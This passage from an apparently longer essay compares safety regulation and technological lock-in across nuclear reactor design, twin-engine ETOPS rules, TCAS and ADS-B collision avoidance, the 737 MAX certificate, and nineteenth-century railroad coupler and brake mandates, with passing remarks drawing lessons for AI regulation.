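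The AEC was spending most of its money for new designs on the sodium-cooled fast breeder, which makes more fuel than it consumes, at a time when planners expected uranium to become scarce. It ended the molten-salt programme in 1973, then briefly revived it. The agency that took over the AEC's research in 1975 closed the programme for good in 1976. Weinberg lost his post as director in 1973, after years of pressing for more research on the safety of light-water plants. In his memoir he recalled a senior congressman telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy.

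The molten-salt reactor still had unsolved problems when the programme ended. The salt had caused fine cracks in the metal that contained it, radioactive tritium could escape through hot pipe walls, and nobody had built the chemical plant needed to clean the salt continuously. In 1994 engineers found that uranium had been migrating as a gas out of the salt stored at Oak Ridge and collecting in pipes and a filter, which created a risk of an accidental chain reaction and led to a long clean-up. Many people now say that officials suppressed a safer reactor, and the remark to Weinberg does suggest that raising safety concerns could harm a person's career. Molten salt might have become the safest of the four designs, but it never ran at a large enough scale for anyone to find out.

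France changed its design path in November 1969, when the government switched from gas-graphite to light-water reactors. The state had developed gas-graphite reactors since the 1950s, partly to make plutonium for weapons, and eventually had nine of them. The national utility, Électricité de France, had come to prefer light water on grounds of cost. President Charles de Gaulle favoured the French design, and the switch came a few months after he resigned. Some fuel had melted in a gas-graphite reactor at Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux a few weeks before the switch, but the debate was already well advanced by then and was mainly about costs and export prospects.

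France could switch because it had built only a handful of large reactors, a single state-owned utility placed all the orders, and the replacement was already available under licence from Westinghouse, after other countries had paid for its early development. In terms of Arthur's model, France left a path on which it was nearly alone to join one with a long lead. A country switching from light water to a design that nobody else was building would have had to pay for all the learning itself. The French experience is therefore weak evidence that a country can easily move to a safer but less developed design.

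### Was light water the wrong choice?

Cowan writes that light water "is considered inferior to other technologies", and the claim that the world settled on the wrong reactor depends heavily on that judgment. In the Offsetting Behaviour blog post *Path dependence* (2011), an economist who doubts most claims of this kind accepts that there is a reasonable case for path dependence in reactors, but asks whether the choice was bad.

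In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three claims that economists often run together. An early choice may last without doing harm, as when someone who starts parting their hair on the left keeps doing so. It may turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. Or it may be a mistake that people could have avoided with the knowledge and arrangements they had. Only this last case, which they call third-degree path dependence, is a market failure that somebody could have corrected, and they think such cases are rare.

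Liebowitz and Margolis mainly argue that someone can profit by getting a better technology adopted. In an example they take from Arthur, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and B is worth only 4, but B improves faster and is better once more than thirty people have adopted it. Buyers who look only at the present choose A, so nobody adopts B. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that anyone who knows about B's potential can buy the rights to it, sell it cheaply to the first users and recover the loss later. On this view, lock-in to the worse technology requires someone to see the opportunity and still fail to take it.

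The companies that sold reactors cheaply to early customers, Westinghouse and General Electric, made the design that already led. They could afford to take losses on fixed-price plants partly because government contracts had already paid for much of the engineering. A rival would have had to match those losses and pay for its own research as well. The government also controlled the fuel and the research budget, so this was hardly a private market. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), in *Path Dependence*, find no empirical support for claims that private markets lock in inferior products, but say that less is known about choices made outside them.

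Cost estimates from the time were too uncertain for anyone to be confident that light water would be the more expensive choice. A 1954 summary of the available studies, cited by Cowan, put the cost of electricity at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour for a boiling-water reactor, 0.65 for a fast breeder, 0.68 for a pressurised-water reactor and 1.03 for the most expensive type, which was cooled by sodium and moderated by graphite. Its author warned that even the gap between the cheapest and most expensive types might be within the margin of error.

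The evidence from later performance is mixed. Cowan compared how much of their potential output reactors had delivered up to 1987, and heavy water did best. Light water did much better when he compared national averages instead of individual reactors, largely because of Belgium and Sweden, but it still trailed heavy water. The figures do not allow for differences in regulation between countries. They also end before light water improved in the United States, where plants ran at less than 60% of capacity for much of the 1980s and have run at around 90% since the early 2000s. In 1997, Ontario's utility decided to lay up seven of its heavy-water reactors because of poor maintenance and management.

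The record of gas cooling is just as uneven. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors were notorious for delays, but Cowan notes that they had become more reliable than other types by the mid-1980s. Some later closed partly because their graphite had cracked. A helium-cooled reactor at Fort St. Vrain, Colorado, spent so much time under repair that its owner shut it down after about ten years of commercial operation.

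The accident record also doesn't settle which design is safer. Light-water reactors melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979 and at Fukushima in 2011, where more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The worst accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, happened in a reactor that combined graphite with water cooling, a design in which losing water sped up the chain reaction. Rival designs have run for far fewer years in total, and molten-salt reactors have hardly run at all, so a low accident count among them is weak evidence of safety. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. That may be right, but the safer reactor does not yet exist.

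The strongest criticism is of how the United States made the decision. It could have built two or three types at a moderate scale and compared them before subsidising exports of one, and the agency in charge wanted more research before Shippingport. Cowan compares the problem to a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. A player learns about an arm only by pulling it, and using a technology also improves it. Someone who cares only about the next payout will stay with whichever arm did well first, but a government that expected to rely on reactors for a century had good reason to keep trying other designs. The charge of an avoidable mistake therefore has some force against the way the United States searched, though it remains unproven that choosing light water was itself a mistake.

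### Control comes early and knowledge comes late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty in general terms. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, skills and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

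Light water fits the pattern closely, because its main safety problem grew with the size of the plant. Fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 7% of the reactor's full thermal power. A plant that generates 200 megawatts of electricity makes about 600 megawatts of heat, so just after shutdown it still produces around 40 megawatts, while a 926-megawatt plant produces more than 190. The World Nuclear Association's *Small Nuclear Power Reactors* explains that a small reactor loses heat more easily because it has more surface for its volume, so it can do without much of the equipment that a large one needs to stay cool. A submarine's reactor is small and also surrounded by the sea. The Navy chose water partly because it allowed a small core, and the utilities then built the same kind of reactor many times larger.

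Regulators realised only in the mid-1960s that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment building meant to hold it. By then the wave of orders had begun. Regulators responded by requiring more pumps, backup power and emergency cooling, all active measures. Changing to another type of reactor would have reduced the hazard itself, but nobody had a large plant of another type ready to sell in the United States.

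Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, so he advised people to prefer technologies they can correct later and to keep alternatives available so that a wrong choice does less harm. For reactors, this would have meant funding a second and a third type for about a decade with no promise of a return. Timing matters because, in Arthur's model, the subsidy needed to shift adoption to an alternative is small at first and soon becomes very large. The model does not show which alternatives deserve the money. The AEC spent heavily on one alternative, the fast breeder, but the United States never built a commercial fleet of breeders.

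### What it costs to leave the path

Every commercial power reactor in the United States today uses ordinary water, and the efforts to change this show roughly how hard it is. Until recently, a company with another design had to work through rules written for water-cooled plants and ask for exemptions where they made no sense. In 2019 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975, to write a framework for any type of reactor by the end of 2027. The commission published its proposal, known as Part 53, in October 2024, more than fifty years after the design criteria for water reactors.

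In December 2023 the commission let Kairos Power build Hermes, a test reactor in Oak Ridge that is cooled by molten salt but uses solid fuel, and will produce heat but no electricity. It was the first reactor not cooled by water that the commission had approved for construction in more than 50 years. TerraPower, founded by Bill Gates, applied in March 2024 to build a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The commission's staff finished the safety review in December 2025, after 21 months, which is quick by the commission's past standards.

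The federal government agreed to pay up to half the cost of the TerraPower plant, as much as $2 billion, or about $5,800 per kilowatt of capacity. This figure overstates the lasting cost of changing designs, because the first plant's cost includes development for all the later ones. Light-water reactors have also lost much of the price advantage they gained from their head start. Two large ones completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion, or over $13,000 per kilowatt, after American builders had gone decades without finishing a new design.

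Rules written for water-cooled reactors explain part of the delay for other designs, but some of the cost of licensing comes with any new reactor, even one with a familiar design. NuScale, which developed a small light-water reactor, has said that it spent more than $500 million preparing its application for design certification. The World Nuclear Association says that licences for small reactors do not necessarily cost less than those for large ones.

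Fuel has been harder to replace than the rules. The TerraPower reactor needs uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, which light-water plants do not use, and Russia was the only commercial supplier. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, TerraPower delayed its planned opening by at least two years. A new reactor design needs its own supply chain, and suppliers hesitate to invest until they see enough customers. A developer that changes how it trains an AI model has no fuel industry to rebuild, although other commitments may make the change difficult.

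Countries where the state directs the industry have moved further with alternative designs, but slowly. China began building a pair of gas-cooled reactors in Shandong in 2012 and began operating them commercially in December 2023. Together they produce about 200 megawatts, a fifth of the output of one ordinary light-water unit. In 2023 China also started up a small molten-salt test reactor in the Gobi Desert, more than fifty years after Oak Ridge shut down its own. Russia has operated sodium-cooled fast reactors for decades. Both countries still order mostly light-water reactors.

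## Fixing the equipment or fixing the result: collision avoidance and twin-engine aircraft

Some of the American rules that slowed alternatives to light-water reactors applied only to one kind of equipment. A regulator can avoid this problem with a performance standard, which sets only the required result. Aviation has used both kinds of rule. For twin-engine airliners on ocean routes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gradually moved from rules based on the number of engines to rules based on how often engines fail. To keep airliners from colliding, Congress required airlines to install one particular system, and nearly forty years later it is still debating how to introduce the next one.

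### From counting engines to counting failures

In 1936 American airlines flying aircraft with two piston engines had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along the route. In 1953 regulators introduced the 60-minute rule, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), a guide for airlines. The rule required aircraft with two or three engines to stay within an hour of a suitable airport, measured at their speed with one engine stopped. Regulators exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964, leaving only twins under the limit.

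On ocean routes, the rule worked as a design standard. Twins had to detour past airports in Canada, Greenland and Iceland to cross the North Atlantic, so airlines that wanted to fly directly bought aircraft with three or four engines. They paid for the added safety in fuel and maintenance on every flight.

Jet engines proved much more reliable than piston engines, and the industry pressed for longer limits. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency granted its first exceptions, of 75 minutes, in the Caribbean in 1977. In June 1985 it issued guidance for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, because airlines wanted to fly twins between the United States and Europe. It raised the limit to 180 minutes in 1988. The programme was called ETOPS, for extended operations by twins.

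The FAA tied each extension to the rate of in-flight shutdowns, the number of times per 1,000 engine-hours that an engine stopped or the crew had to stop it. Each combination of aircraft and engine needed a rate no higher than about 0.05 to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport and 0.02 to fly up to 180. The evidence normally had to come from at least 250,000 engine-hours of ordinary service. An airline also needed a year's experience with the aircraft before it could fly at the 120-minute limit, and a year at that limit before it could go to 180, so flying under each limit produced evidence for the next.

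Besides using the shutdown rate, the FAA required at least three independent electrical generators and a cargo fire-suppression system that would last 15 minutes longer than the longest diversion. These requirements were closer to design standards, and they covered dangers that a count of engine failures would miss.

### The chance of losing both engines

*AMC 20-6 rev. 2*, guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, gives a formula for calculating the risk of losing both engines from engine shutdown rates. The formula uses manufacturers' data showing that engines fail at about half their overall rate in cruise, and at about twice that rate when one engine has to work harder because the other has stopped.

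Suppose a twin-engine aircraft with a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours makes a ten-hour flight that is never more than three hours from an airport. For the first seven hours, each engine has a shutdown risk of 0.01 per 1,000 hours, so the chance that one of them stops is 2 × 7 × 0.00001 = 0.00014, or about 1 in 7,100. The other engine must then run for three hours at a risk of 0.04 per 1,000 hours, so the chance that it also stops is 3 × 0.00004 = 0.00012, or about 1 in 8,300. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is the product, about 1 in 60 million flights.

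| Farthest from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that one engine stops | Chance that the other stops on the way to the airport | Chance of losing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.05 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 12.5 million flights |
| 3 hours | 0.02 | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 60 million flights |
| 5 hours | 0.01 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 million flights |

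The aircraft in the last row flies much farther from land than the one in the first, yet is 16 times less likely to lose both engines. The calculation multiplies two small probabilities, so halving the shutdown rate cuts the risk to a quarter.

EASA accepts no more than 3 such losses per billion flying hours for flights up to 180 minutes from an airport. The middle row works out to 1.7 and the first row to 8. The FAA did approve aircraft for 120 minutes at a rate of 0.05, but the manufacturer had to show that planned repairs and design changes would lower the rate to 0.02.

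### When one mistake stops every engine

The multiplication is valid only if the two engine failures are independent. On 5 May 1983, a three-engine Lockheed L-1011 of Eastern Air Lines left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. The crew shut down one engine because its oil pressure had dropped, and turned back. Then the other two engines stopped. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA*, the aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the first engine. Everyone landed safely.

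Mechanics had left the oil seals off the same part in all three engines. The NTSB (1984) also blamed supervisors who had repeatedly failed to make mechanics follow the procedure. The 60-minute rule would not have helped, because it no longer applied to aircraft with three engines.

Suppose that one engine shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. On the ten-hour flight with a three-hour limit, the chance of a first shutdown was 0.00014, so the chance of losing both engines to a shared cause is a thousandth of that, or 1 in 7.1 million flights. This is more than eight times the risk from independent failures. Staying closer to an airport barely helps, since an airliner without power can glide for only about 20 minutes. Making engines more reliable helps less than it does against independent failures, because halving the shutdown rate only halves the shared-cause risk.

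The trade publication Defense Daily made the same point when the FAA was preparing to revise its rules, but put the increase from such a shared cause at 1,668 times. On its own assumptions, the correct figure is about 17 times, but the concern was justified. By then, twins were making about 1,000 extended flights a day. With one shared cause in 1,000 shutdowns, the example above implies that a twin would lose both engines about once in 17 years. In 2001, two twins lost power in both engines within five months. A United Airlines Boeing 767 did so briefly while climbing out of Hawaii, and an Air Transat Airbus A330 ran out of fuel over the Atlantic after a leak and glided to the Azores. One year proves little about the long-term rate, but it suggests that one in 1,000 was optimistic.

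EASA says that most accidents involving engines have come from shared causes, crew errors and similar events. Its limit of 3 per billion covers only independent failures, so regulators have to address the other causes separately. The FAA tells airlines to avoid doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit. When they cannot avoid it, they must use separate mechanics or close supervision, and check the work before the aircraft reaches the remote part of its route. This rule would have addressed the mistake on the Eastern flight, although it does not concern engine reliability.

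### The 2007 rule and the end of the four-engine airliner

Between 1985 and 2004, extended flights by twin-engine aircraft grew from fewer than 1,000 a month to more than 1,000 a day. The FAA had once thought 0.02 was the best shutdown rate the industry could achieve, but engines reached 0.01 or lower. The FAA attributes the improvement to design changes and to the maintenance that manufacturers and airlines undertook to keep their fleets within the limits. Manufacturers had a strong commercial reason to do this, because airlines with ocean routes had little use for an engine that exceeded the limit.

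In January 2007 the FAA turned its guidance into a regulation and allowed some twins to fly more than 180 minutes from an airport. The required shutdown rate for most of these flights is 0.01, according to training material from ARSA (2024), a trade association for repair stations. The FAA also applied some of the same precautions to passenger aircraft with three or four engines on routes more than 180 minutes from an airport, because extra engines do not help with a fire or a loss of cabin pressure.

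Aircraft that lose cabin pressure have to descend to about 10,000 feet, where they burn fuel faster. A Boeing study found that a four-engine aircraft with normal reserves that did this roughly 7 to 12 hours into a 16-hour flight could reach neither its destination nor its starting point. The existing rules required enough oxygen for this emergency but not enough fuel. Operators and manufacturers of the larger aircraft argued that new rules were unnecessary after 35 years of safe flying. The FAA dropped the special maintenance programme for their engines and exempted most cargo flights, but it kept the fuel requirement.

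Airlines now use twin-engine aircraft for almost all long flights, mainly because two engines cost less to run than four. Airbus ended production of the four-engine A340 in 2011 and of the A380 in 2021, and Boeing delivered the last 747 in January 2023. No airliner on an extended twin-engine flight is known to have crashed because both engines failed for unrelated reasons. This is consistent with the calculations, but the record would probably look the same if the true risk were several times higher.

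The shutdown rate has weaknesses as a measure. A fleet of 100 twins that fly ten hours a day can have seven shutdowns a year and stay under 0.01, but a fleet of ten exceeds the limit with one. The FAA therefore investigates the cause before it restricts a small airline, and will not withdraw approval because of a high rate alone. Crews can also keep a troubled engine running at idle, which is not counted as a shutdown but may let a fault get worse. Defense Daily suggested tracking those cases as well.

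### How TCAS works

On 31 August 1986 a small private plane entered controlled airspace near Los Angeles without permission and collided with an Aeroméxico DC-9 over the suburb of Cerritos. The collision killed 67 people in the two aircraft and 15 on the ground. Engineers had been working on ways to prevent such collisions since the 1950s. In December 1987 Congress required airliners with more than 30 passenger seats to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) by the end of 1991, and it later extended the deadline to the end of 1993.

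TCAS relies on the transponder, a radio that replies with an aircraft's identity or altitude when it receives a query. About once a second, TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft. It uses the time each reply takes to calculate the distance to the other aircraft, and compares successive replies to calculate how fast that distance is shrinking. It divides the distance by that speed to estimate the time left before the aircraft are closest.

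Two airliners flying straight at each other at 480 knots close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute. When they are about nine nautical miles apart, they are 35 seconds from collision. At cruising height, TCAS first warns the pilots of nearby traffic, then at about this point instructs them to climb or descend. A crew that takes five seconds to react and then climbs at 1,500 feet a minute gains 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds. If the other aircraft descends at the same rate, they pass 1,500 feet apart.

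The two systems must send their aircraft in opposite directions, so they exchange messages before instructing the pilots. If one manufacturer's equipment could not read another's messages, two well-made systems could direct both crews to climb. A performance standard that required each airline to avoid collisions would not solve this, because the result also depends on the equipment in the other aircraft. Railroads later faced a similar problem with train control, since one company's locomotives often run on another's tracks.

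The benefit also depends on the other aircraft's transponder. If the other aircraft has an ordinary transponder that reports its altitude, TCAS can detect it, but only the crew with TCAS receives instructions. If the transponder does not report altitude, as in the small plane at Cerritos, TCAS can only warn that an aircraft is near. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. For this reason, the FAA also required altitude-reporting transponders in most aircraft near busy airports.

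| Collision | Deaths | What the equipment could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cerritos, United States, 1986 | 82 | The airliner had no TCAS, and the other plane did not report its altitude |
| Charkhi Dadri, India, 1996 | 349 | Neither aircraft had TCAS |
| Überlingen, Germany, 2002 | 71 | TCAS gave both crews correct instructions, but one crew did not follow them |
| Mato Grosso, Brazil, 2006 | 154 | One aircraft's transponder was not transmitting, so neither crew received a warning |
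| Washington, United States, 2025 | 67 | The aircraft were too low for TCAS to give instructions |

No US airliner had a fatal mid-air collision between the 1993 deadline and January 2025. At least two did in the fifteen years before the deadline, not counting the Mexican airliner at Cerritos. A collision over San Diego in 1978 killed 144 people, and one over Utah in 1987 killed ten. TCAS accounts for much of the improvement, but the new transponder rules and better warning systems for air traffic controllers probably helped too.

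### Überlingen and the slow arrival of ACAS X

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo Boeing 757 and a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 carrying many schoolchildren were flying towards the same point over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling the traffic alone, with some of the centre's warning equipment out of service. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided.

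The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly, but the rules for people were weak. Pilots' manuals differed on whether TCAS or the controller had priority, and the controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given. A year and a half earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after a similar conflict. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, clarified that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. Requiring the same equipment had made the machines compatible, but crews needed another rule to act in the same way.

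Engineers also improved the software so that it would reverse its instructions more reliably if one aircraft did the opposite of what it was told. They completed the new standard in 2008, and the European Union required it in all large airliners from December 2015, more than thirteen years after the collision.

The intended successor, ACAS X, has taken longer still. The FAA began funding its development around 2008. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, while ACAS X uses a large table that a computer calculated from a model of how aircraft are likely to move. The calculation assigns a very large penalty to a collision and a small one to a needless alarm, then finds the instruction with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The standard for the airliner version came out in 2018. Yet a 2026 bill in Congress would direct the FAA to start writing rules on it, according to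 AVweb's *House Set To Vote on ALERT Act Next Week* (2026).

Any replacement for TCAS has to work safely alongside thousands of aircraft that still carry it, and an airline with working TCAS gains little by replacing it first. Each aircraft with TCAS made the system more useful to the others, an example of increasing returns, and the same effect now slows its replacement. The designers of ACAS X dealt with part of this problem by keeping the messages that aircraft exchange and changing how each aircraft chooses the instruction it gives its pilots.

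### The Washington collision and the 2026 bills

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was about 300 feet above the Potomac River. TCAS does not instruct pilots to climb or descend that close to the ground, where a sudden descent could be fatal, so the jet's crew received only a traffic warning.

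Another technology, ADS-B, could have helped earlier. With ADS-B Out, an aircraft broadcasts its position about once a second. ADS-B In receives these signals and shows pilots the nearby traffic. Aircraft in crowded US airspace must already carry ADS-B Out but need not carry ADS-B In (Funk, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, 2026). The Army helicopter was flying without ADS-B Out because of security concerns, although it was on a training flight. Ground stations can relay the radar positions of some aircraft that do not broadcast their own. The pilots' union president notes in AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act* (2026) that the NTSB found ADS-B In would have given the jet's crew about a minute to identify the helicopter instead of 19 seconds.

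Congress then divided over how to write the rule. In late 2025 the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required aircraft that already had to carry ADS-B Out to carry ADS-B In as well by the end of 2031. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told senators that the collision "wouldn't have occurred" if the bill had been law, according to Roll Call's *Panels unveil aviation safety text as House sets vote on Senate bill* (2026). In February 2026 the bill fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House.

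The House preferred its own ALERT Act, which relied more on performance standards written by the FAA and allowed alternatives such as portable receivers. Homendy opposed an early version because it did not implement the NTSB's recommendation on ADS-B In, but later said that the amended bill addressed all 50 of the board's recommendations. The House passed it by 396 votes to 10 in April (AVweb, *House Passes ALERT Act*, 2026). On 17 November, senators announced a deal to require airliners and other civilian aircraft to carry equipment that helps pilots locate nearby traffic. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the provisions on military aircraft were still under negotiation, so the bill had not become law.

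There is a good case for allowing different receivers. Every aircraft has to broadcast a signal the others can read, but a private pilot's portable screen and an airliner's built-in display can both show it. Exemptions from broadcasting are harder to defend, since one aircraft that doesn't broadcast takes protection away from everyone near it.

### How an old certificate preserves an old design

When regulators tighten a standard, they often exempt existing aircraft. In its 2007 rule, the FAA cited the Air Transat flight as a reason to require a low-fuel warning early enough for the crew to divert, but it exempted twin-engine aircraft with existing certificates on flights up to 180 minutes from an airport. Such exemptions avoid expensive changes to aircraft that may be performing well, but they can also make it cheaper to keep selling an old design.

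Boeing first obtained a certificate for the 737 in 1967. A manufacturer can add a new version to an existing certificate, and the parts it does not significantly change often need to meet only the older standards. Airlines like this approach because their pilots can switch between versions with little extra training. In 2011, after Airbus offered its competing A320 with more efficient engines, Boeing chose to update the 737 again instead of designing a new aircraft.

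The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the 737 MAX's larger engines farther forward and higher. This made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down and relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

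Boeing could have made the same mistake with a sensor on a new aircraft, so the old certificate does not fully explain the crashes. But extending the old design did create the problem that MCAS was meant to solve, and Boeing wanted to avoid retraining pilots, which gave it a reason to keep the changes inconspicuous. The MAX also kept an older system for alerting pilots to faults. In 2020 Congress gave manufacturers two years before new certificates would require a modern one. As the deadline arrived, Congress exempted the remaining MAX versions, subject to some safety improvements. Boeing already had orders for those versions, and requiring the modern system would have delayed them.

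### When each kind of rule works

The FAA could use a performance standard for engines because it could count small failures long before they caused a disaster. A large fleet has several engine shutdowns a year, nearly all harmless, and each gives the manufacturer something to fix. Collisions between airliners are too rare for any airline to have a meaningful collision rate. A regulator who set a maximum rate would learn that an airline had exceeded it only after many people had died. Near misses offer some evidence, but they often involve two operators, and it may be unclear which should have done better.

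An airline can also improve its own engines without help from its competitors, but it cannot make collision avoidance work alone, which is the strongest reason for a design standard. The standard needs to cover only what aircraft must have in common, such as the signals they exchange and the direction pilots turn to avoid each other. If it also specifies how each system reaches its decisions, engineers will need the regulator's approval for every improvement.

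Regulators who use a performance standard need to look more closely at what the measurement leaves out. The shutdown rate showed that engines had become reliable enough for longer flights, but it didn't measure the risk that a mechanic would make the same mistake on every engine. Regulators therefore had to keep some requirements on equipment and maintenance. Anyone who writes a rule on how readable an AI model's reasoning must be will also have to ask what a score misses. The 60-minute rule was easier to check than the rules that replaced it, since an inspector could count the engines. The FAA now needs reliable reports from manufacturers and airlines around the world, and those firms know they could lose their ocean routes if they report a bad number.

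## Making a divided industry adopt one safety system: railroad brakes, couplers and train control

No airline could guard against collisions alone, so Congress made them all carry the same system, TCAS. American railroads had faced a similar problem a century earlier with the couplers that joined their cars and the brakes that stopped them. By the late 1880s safer versions of both existed and the industry's own engineers had tested them, yet fewer than one freight car in ten had either. Ten years after Congress required them in 1893, almost every car had the safer coupler and four in five had the brake. In 2008 Congress ordered a far more complicated system that stops trains automatically, and the railroads took twelve years to finish it. A 2015 rule on electronic brakes lasted only three years.

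### How brakemen got hurt

In the 1870s, an iron link held by a pin at each end joined most freight cars. A brakeman stood between the cars as they came together, guided the link into its slot and dropped the pin. To uncouple them, he stepped back between the cars and pulled the pin, often while they were moving. Brakemen said they could recognise a fellow trainman at a distance by his missing fingers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*.

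Stopping the train was even more dangerous. Each car had its own hand brake, worked by a wheel on the roof. To slow the train, brakemen ran along the tops of the moving cars from one wheel to the next, even at night and on ice. Some fell, and others hit low bridges. Economic historian Mark Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* puts deaths from falls and low bridges at 3.25 per thousand trainmen in 1889, compared with 1.73 from coupling. From all causes, American trainmen died at twice the British rate.

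Railroads paid little for these accidents. Courts usually denied compensation if a worker had accepted the risk of the job or if a fellow employee had caused the injury. Surveys of workers in general from around 1900 found that only about half the families of those killed on the job received anything, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. In 1889 President Benjamin Harrison told Congress that the danger to railroad workers was "as great as that of a soldier in time of war". In the year to June 1891, railroads reported 26,140 injured employees, more than 9,400 of them hurt while coupling or uncoupling cars.

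### Why no railroad gained by changing alone

Eli Janney, a dry goods clerk in Virginia, patented a better coupler in 1873. It worked like two hooked hands that closed on each other when the cars met. The Pennsylvania Railroad adopted it for passenger cars in 1876 but left links and pins on its 13,697 freight cars. Air brakes, which the engineer controls from the locomotive, also spread faster on passenger cars. In 1889, about 92% of passenger cars but less than 8% of freight cars had automatic air brakes, according to figures cited in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984).

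Passenger cars mostly stayed on their own company's tracks. Railroads began exchanging freight cars in 1865 to avoid unloading goods wherever two lines met, and a car could be away from its owner for months or even years, according to Invention & Technology's *Changing Trains*. A Janney coupler protected a brakeman only if the next car had a compatible one.

If a tenth of all freight cars had the new coupler and trains mixed cars at random, both cars would have it at only one joint in a hundred. A company that owned a twentieth of the country's cars and converted all of them would make one joint in 400 automatic, and many of those joints would be on other companies' lines. The company would pay the whole cost of conversion, but its own brakemen would still work mostly with links and pins.

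Air brakes gave an early adopter somewhat more benefit. The air runs through a pipe from car to car, so a car without a pipe cuts off the cars behind it, but a company could place its braked cars together behind the locomotive. Some western railroads, which had mountain routes and long hauls, adopted air brakes early, and their common ownership made it easier to act together. By 1891 the Northern Pacific had air brakes on 75% to 80% of its freight cars, according to Stanford University's *Corporate and Business Organization*.

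Historians disagree about whether the other companies were foolish to wait. Albert Fishlow, an economist, calculated that air brakes raised productivity much less than steel rails did, and suggested that the delay was rational. Usselman replies that managers at the time did not understand the economic effects well enough to make that calculation. Either way, the calculation covered the railroads' own costs and revenues and took little account of injuries to brakemen.

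### The car builders settle on a design

The managers who bought and repaired railroad cars had formed the Master Car Builders' Association in 1867. For years they raised the coupler question at meetings and postponed a decision, partly because there were so many designs. The Patent Office had issued more than 4,000 coupler patents by 1887, and a railroad that converted early might have picked a design that nobody else used.

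In 1885 the association tested 42 couplers at Buffalo and chose twelve for trials in ordinary service, as Scientific American's *Car Builders Perplexed About Car Couplers* reported the following year. In 1887 it chose the Janney type. The firm that controlled the patent then gave up part of its rights, so other manufacturers could make compatible couplers without paying for a licence. Only the outline of the surfaces that meet had to match, and makers could improve the rest. According to Vantuono's *Mechanical focus*, the outline in use today goes back to the 1888 design.

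The association also tested brakes on long freight trains at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and 1887. To apply an air brake, the engineer lets air out of the pipe, and the drop in pressure sets the brake on each car. On a long train the pressure fell at the front well before it fell at the rear, so the rear cars ran into the ones already slowing. George Westinghouse, who had invented the brake, enlarged the pipe and altered the valve on each car so that it also released air, which passed the pressure drop along the train much faster. If Congress had required air brakes on freight trains in 1885, railroads would have had to buy a version that did not work well on long trains.

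But the association could only recommend a design. In 1888 fewer than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers, and most companies seem to have been waiting for the others to act first. A few states passed coupler laws, which had little effect on cars that crossed state lines. Opponents of a national law put its cost at $25 million to $30 million and said it would bankrupt the industry. Lorenzo Coffin, a farmer and part-time preacher who had seen a brakeman's hand crushed, campaigned for a national law through the 1880s and won President Harrison's support.

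### The Safety Appliance Act

Harrison signed Congress's *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* on 2 March 1893. From 1 January 1898, every car in interstate traffic needed couplers that joined on impact and that men could release without going between the cars. Every train needed enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without hand brakes. The act named no patent or manufacturer.

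Congress left some technical details to the industry. Couplers meet properly only if they are at about the same height, so the act gave the railroads' own association 90 days to propose a standard height and required the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, to set one if the association did not. The Commission adopted the association's figure that June.

The fine was only $100 per violation, but two other provisions gave companies reasons to comply. A railroad that had fitted enough brakes could refuse cars without them from other lines, so a holdout risked losing the car exchanges its business depended on. The law also no longer treated a worker injured by unlawful equipment as having accepted the risk, even if he had known about it.

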